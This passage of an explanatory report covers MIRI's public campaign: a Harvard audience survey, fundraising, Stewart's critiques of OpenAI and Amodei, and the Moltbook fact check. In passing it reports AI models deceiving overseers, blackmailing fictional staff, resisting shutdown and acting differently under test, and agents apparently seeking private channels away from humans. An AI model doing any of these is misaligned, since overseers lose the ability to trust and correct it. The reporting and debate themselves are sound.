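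Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont on superintelligence, and a two-minute clip from Sanders's video of the meeting spread widely on X. On 30 April Sanders hosted a livestreamed forum called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". He told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, and pointed to nuclear arms treaties as a model. International cooperation is close to what MIRI asks for. But Sanders had heard from several researchers and cited a long list of experts, so nobody can tell how much of his position came from the book.

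The book may have had more influence in private. MIRI said in December 2025 that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It didn't name them, and they may have said so partly out of politeness. MIRI added that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action.

Later events are harder to connect with the campaign. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson ended a public debate, with the book's co-author Soares on the panel, by calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. In autumn 2026 MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, and cited a resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees.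 These people work with AI every day and had plenty of their own reasons to worry. Apart from Tyson's remark, nothing in MIRI's account ties these events to the book.

### The survey at Harvard

The only before-and-after measurement comes from a talk that Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions at the start and at the end, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as the claim that training on human writing makes language models easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

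The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because a few people crossing the middle of the group can move the median by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change.

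People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the topic before. The fall among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

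This audience was very different from the general public, so the Harvard figures are weak evidence of what most people believe. The event listing, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), states in its first sentence that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". Before Soares spoke, the median attendee thought catastrophe about as likely as not. In the 2023 survey that Stewart worked on, the median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question that did not mention companies being unimpeded.

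Although the audience was self-selected, the survey can still show whether people curious enough to come changed their minds, because it compares each person's answers before and after the talk. At Harvard, about a third moved toward Soares's view, at least for the evening. But the survey had no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more worry after such a talk, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. The result is encouraging for MIRI's belief that newcomers are receptive, but only 16 of the 89 were close to being newcomers. Hearing Soares in person for an hour may also affect people quite differently from reading his book.

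### Money, staff and AI StopWatch

In December 2025, MIRI tried to build on the launch with its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to end the year with about $10 million and wanted $16 million, enough for two years, so it set a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

Some potential donors wanted more evidence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked what MIRI's recent projects were, what they had cost, which had succeeded, and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee replied that the institute prefers to stay flexible and try unusual things, most of which will probably fail, and that donors who want a specific product should give less to MIRI. Speaking personally, the employee called the book "a slam dunk" and said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.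 The reply was frank but didn't explain how anyone could tell that the book had worked. Another reader, who found Collier's review convincing, argued that Yudkowsky's record deserved close scrutiny because money for MIRI could otherwise go to the world's poorest people or to other AI safety groups.

The appeal raised $3.4 million, including the matching grant, or about 57% of the target, but *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes it as the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, though the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money. The book may have brought in some of the new donors, but MIRI doesn't say why they gave. Soon afterwards, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly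 tripled MIRI's reserves.

MIRI spent part of the money on staff. It had said in December that the number of hires would depend partly on funding, and by March the communications team had 13 people. One of the jobs it had hoped to fill was to measure which messages and arguments work, which would partly answer the donors' question.

In March MIRI's larger team reused a method from the book launch when it asked supporters to buy opening-weekend tickets for *The AI Doc*, because strong early sales would keep the film in cinemas longer. The documentary features Yudkowsky, but MIRI did not make it. The film's makers told MIRI that the film sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI thought the film still had not reached a critical mass.

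MIRI announced its news channel, AI StopWatch, at the end of June, but the channel, which MIRI calls an experiment, was already running in May. Unlike a book or a film, it doesn't depend on drawing a lot of attention in a single week. MIRI's writers post news and commentary every day, with a daily digest and a podcast version.

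## Stewart's public arguments with AI companies, and the Moltbook fact check

Stewart has argued under his own name with two of the companies whose work MIRI wants to halt. In March 2025 he responded to OpenAI's account of its approach to safety, and in February 2026 he criticised an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He received his widest press coverage that same month for showing that some frightening posts by AI agents were misleading.

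### The reply to OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained why the company releases AI in stages. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore treated early systems with great caution, and at first held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expected AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company ended by asking for comments from people who disagreed.

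Stewart accepted the offer with *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written for MIRI's Single Author Series. He thanked OpenAI for explaining itself, then criticized its use of the word "continuous" to describe its new view. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when new results follow the trend predicted by past data, even if that trend is very steep. Many other people take the word to mean "slow and gradual".

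Stewart argued that neither sense helps OpenAI. The change the company expects isn't slow, since it thinks AGI will start transforming the world within a few years and that the result will differ from today's world more than today's differs from the 1500s. Stewart thought this transformation would also require new processes, such as AI improving itself, rather than a continuation of existing trends. Being able to predict a dangerous situation doesn't make it safe either. He suspected that OpenAI needed some change of mind to justify decisions that were wrong by the standards of its own earlier statements.

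OpenAI gives the word a meaning that Stewart did not address. It expects many systems between today's and AGI, each providing lessons about the next, and that could be true even if they all arrive within a few years. But the company needs enough time to learn each lesson, and that lesson has to apply to the next system. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

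Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attacked the same point more precisely in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He called OpenAI's document mostly "very good" and agreed that releasing models in stages helps for now. But he counted several apparent jumps already, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and thought the most important ones were still to come. Greater ability can both stop safety methods from working and make failure far more dangerous, so the two may happen at the same time.

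He also defended OpenAI's past caution about GPT-2. People had demanded that the company openly release the full model immediately, when nobody knew what it would do. Fears about the model look silly now only because they turned out to be wrong. Mowshowitz concluded that releasing in stages is a good policy only if a company also uses it to work out when to stop.

OpenAI names "embracing uncertainty" as its first principle, but Stewart wrote that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, people should wait until they know how to build it safely. He took OpenAI to imply that only building more powerful AI can produce real evidence. He replied that the last 50,000 years already support the theory that cleverer beings have a great advantage over less clever ones. For instance, many large animals died out around the time humans reached their region. He added that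 people could test the theory further by competing with something cleverer than themselves, but that nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that will probably kill them.

His reading of OpenAI is too strong. The company wrote that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which doesn't rule out theory. It also described testing models in secure settings, limiting some of them to trusted users, and acting before a risk has fully developed.

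Stewart compared OpenAI's language with two old advertisements. In 1954 a tobacco industry committee told smokers that numerous scientists questioned the statistics on lung cancer. In 1997 the oil company Mobil said that scientists would probably understand global warming better within a decade, but the information wasn't available yet. The tobacco comparison is unfair. The committee cast doubt on whether its product did harm, while OpenAI lists misaligned AI as one of three main kinds of failure and admits that the worst outcome could be an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The Mobil comparison is closer, because Mobil used gaps in knowledge to put off a decision.

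His argument about what OpenAI had left out was stronger. The company's example of a safety method that improves along with AI was its finding that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws. Stewart pointed out that this research dated from June 2022. A year later OpenAI had announced that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are.

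OpenAI also recommended remote monitoring and secure containment for powerful agents. Yet in 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote that he wasn't very optimistic that safeguards of this kind would stop anything but accidents. A company may change its mind, but OpenAI didn't mention these earlier views in its new statement. Mowshowitz, too, wished that OpenAI had plainly written "extinction".

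Stewart also objected to OpenAI's hope that more intelligent AI will help to align superintelligence, which OpenAI concedes is "not yet proven". He said that nobody knows how to make an AI that reliably tries to solve alignment, since that is itself an alignment problem. An AI able to solve such a hard problem, he argued, might also be able to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows how much ability either would take, so a company that keeps building in the hope of a solution may get the catastrophe first. He concluded that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction must show that it won't. In the meantime, he said, it should stop racing, speak openly about extinction, and explain why it disagrees with people who think alignment is extremely hard.

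Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had a similar complaint. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the company was leaning toward releasing its models unless someone had indisputable evidence of immediate danger.

Regulators hold drug makers to something like Stewart's standard. But a drug company can first test its product on a few volunteers, and nobody can yet say what would prove a superintelligence safe. In practice, his standard means not building one for a long time, which MIRI wants anyway. OpenAI said that new evidence could change its approach, but it did not say what evidence, or what it would do if AI turned out not to help with alignment.

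OpenAI later reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways its tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and the method did work in this case. But it worked because people could recover from the failures, and Stewart was arguing about a system whose failures nobody would survive.

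### The argument over Amodei's essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. In it, he writes that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields may be only one or two years away. He compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks whether such a country might take over the world. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

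Stewart criticised the essay on X, and Liron Shapira invited him onto the podcast *Doom Debates* to go through his objections. Shapira said at the start that he agreed with nearly all of them. He often ended a long speech with "correct?", and Stewart usually said yes, so neither of them really defended Amodei's position.

Shapira put his p(doom) at about 50%, and Stewart put his at 75%. Stewart had first given a range to make clear that he was stating a belief rather than a measurement.

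Stewart thought Amodei's essay was well written and agreed with its broadest message, that AI is very powerful and could end badly. But he found the tone far too calm for someone who expects such powerful AI within two years and doesn't know how to control it. "The house is on fire," he said. Mowshowitz was milder in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He called Amodei's essay good in many respects and thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading it.

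Stewart objected most to the word "inevitable". Amodei tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". Stewart called this a straw man. He said that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would just be relaxing, and that the real issue is whether the risk is high enough to require a change of course. He also complained that nobody could answer the charge because Amodei didn't say whom he meant.

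Stewart is right about MIRI, which would have no reason to campaign if nothing could help. But Amodei denies that misalignment is certain or "even probable, from first principles", and the second denial contradicts someone with a p(doom) of 75%. Amodei also wrote that many people had thought soberly about AI risk for years, which neither Stewart nor Shapira mentioned.

Amodei is referring to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so a capable AI will tend to seek them whatever its goal. He says pessimists mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof". After more than a decade of work on AI, he has learned how often neat stories about its behaviour turn out wrong, and he thinks people who don't build it every day underestimate this.

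Stewart answered that every prediction about the future needs a theory connecting it to what people have already seen. He found it strange to fault an argument for not being proof. He added that people can see instrumental convergence at work in nature, games and human society, and that Amodei should share anything he knows from inside Anthropic that disproves it.

Shapira suggested a kinder reading, that Amodei isn't convinced yet but evidence would convince him. "Perhaps so," said Stewart, who admitted that he was combining remarks from different parts of the essay. He also returned to the tobacco companies, whose internal documents later showed that they had knowingly deceived the public. He called deliberate deception the most cynical interpretation of Amodei's behaviour and offered unconscious bias as another, but he had no evidence for either. His defence of theory also misses part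 of Amodei's argument, that forecasts of what an AI will generalise from its training have often failed.

He did better when he asked what evidence Amodei was waiting for. Amodei reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deceived its overseers in one experiment and blackmailed fictional employees in another. Stewart said executives who stand to lose enormous wealth should commit in advance to what would make them stop, because otherwise they can always persuade themselves that they haven't reached that point. Amodei supports laws that make companies disclose what they find. He says strong evidence would justify equally strong rules, but he never says how strong the evidence would have to be.

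Amodei's most specific objection is that pessimists assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal and choose its actions purely by their results. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike motives from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among them. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out its own means, which might include seizing power.

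Stewart replied that the number of goals makes no difference, since anyone who wants three things can call the combination one goal. The thought experiment about an AI that only wants to make paperclips uses a single goal because that is easy to picture, but the argument doesn't depend on there being only one. He saw no reason why complicated motives should cancel out into safe ones. He also thought that a system capable of scientific breakthroughs or superhuman military strategy would have to care about outcomes. He said that in a war, a general who has won real battles will beat an actor who has played generals in films.

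This addresses only the word "single" in the objection. Someone with many motives may refuse certain means whatever the result, and Amodei hopes to train AI to be like that. Stewart granted that less single-minded minds could exist, but said that companies aren't trying to make them. In a LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter quoted the passage on narrow goals and said the straw man accusation was false.

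Amodei is also closer to MIRI than the conversation suggested. He worries about a "more moderate" version of the danger. He expects models to develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these to be persistent and destructive, which in a powerful enough model could threaten everyone. A model might, for example, learn rebellion from science fiction or conclude that it is playing a video game it has to win. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability of happening". Shapira nevertheless complained that Amodei hadn't given doom even a couple of percent probability. Stewart didn't challenge this, though he had said earlier that Amodei acknowledged the possibility in a roundabout way.

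They disagree much more about policy. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the formula for building it is so simple that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He would rather deny those countries chips for a few years, so that democracies can use their lead to build AI more carefully.

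Stewart replied that Amodei would be right if AI needed only water, but the simple formula also needs huge amounts of computing power, and the chips are extremely hard to make. Plans for a pause therefore focus on controlling chips. MIRI's technical governance team had drafted a treaty, and Stewart wanted Amodei to argue with its details instead of dismissing the idea. Amodei had called doomerism self-fulfilling. Stewart answered that the same charge applied to calling cooperation impossible, because nobody will try it if that is all they hear. He had enough optimism to think a pause was worth trying for, though he was not optimistic overall. He wished Amodei would at least say that a pause would be good if it could work, which he understood Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to have said at the World Economic Forum.

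Amodei's own plan supports Stewart on chips, because export controls can only work if chips are scarce and governments can control where they go. But a treaty, unlike export controls, needs the rival country's consent. In the interview, Stewart did not explain why an authoritarian government would sign a treaty or keep to it, which is the harder part of Amodei's objection.

### The Moltbook screenshots

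Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, are supposed to post. Many of its agents ran on free software called OpenClaw. Soon after the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026, people began sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion or discussed how to talk without humans listening. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity", and the New York Post said in a headline that bots were plotting humanity's downfall.

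Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook posts about private communication. He reported on X that two of the posts were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI and that the third did not exist. 9to5Mac's *'Reddit for bots' Moltbook (probably) isn't being used to plot an AI uprising* quotes his findings.

The missing post is the clearest of these findings. The other two show that the agents' owners had something to sell, but not that they wrote the posts themselves. Stewart had also begun by claiming that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", which three screenshots can't establish. He was more careful in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), where he suggested that humans had written, or at least directed, some of the viral posts.

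Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found more reasons for doubt. They counted about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents, and discovered a flaw that let outsiders post as any agent on the site.

Reporters cited Stewart's check within days. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, used it to argue against the panic and linked to an article called "Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming to Kill You". Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* also quoted him, while Fortune (2026) credited the findings to an unnamed researcher. 9to5Mac overstated the findings by reporting that all the posts he checked were fake, and called him MIRI's "comms head". He was then a member of the communications team, and by June MIRI's staff page listed him as Head of Outreach.

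Stewart also used the attention to explain what does worry him. He told Field that AI scheming, in which a system secretly works against its overseers, is real, and pointed to research in which OpenAI models tried to avoid shutdown and Anthropic models seemed to behave differently when they recognised a test. He said Moltbook was just "not a very clean experiment", because people can steer their agents with prompts. He told Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that agents acting on their own are "not science fiction" and that companies are making fairly quick progress toward agents that outdo people at everything. Someone at MIRI had an obvious reason to leave the Moltbook scare unchallenged, and Stewart is more believable about scheming because he challenged it.

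A much larger study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from two weeks of activity. OpenClaw agents normally check the site at set intervals of four hours or more, and may post when they do. Li reasoned that an agent running by itself should post at fairly regular times, and that human intervention would disrupt the pattern. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. He treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

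Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. In the 12 February version, four came from accounts with irregular timing, one grew out of the site's design, and one was mixed. An earlier version, which Complex quoted, had three cases with irregular timing, one mixed case, and two with too few posts to classify.

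Li's result supports Stewart's suspicion with far more data, but timing is indirect evidence. An agent can post irregularly because of technical problems, and Li found no link between an account's timing and the signs of human involvement he looked for in its text. Li cites Stewart's check but says it covered screenshots behind headlines about AI consciousness, when Stewart had checked only posts about private communication.

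Li also warned against dismissing Moltbook as pure fabrication, because tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was thrilled by the site at first, conceded that much of it was garbage but said a network of capable agents on this scale was unprecedented. But David Holtz of Columbia Business School found in a working paper that more than 93% of comments got no reply and that over a third of messages copied viral templates word for word.

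Others doubted that even the genuine bot posts showed much independence. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quoted MIT Technology Review's verdict of "more puppetry than autonomy", since people set up the agents and tell them how to behave. Stewart told Huamani that the site probably held human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on subjects a human had chosen. That description fits Li's figures better than Stewart's original post did.
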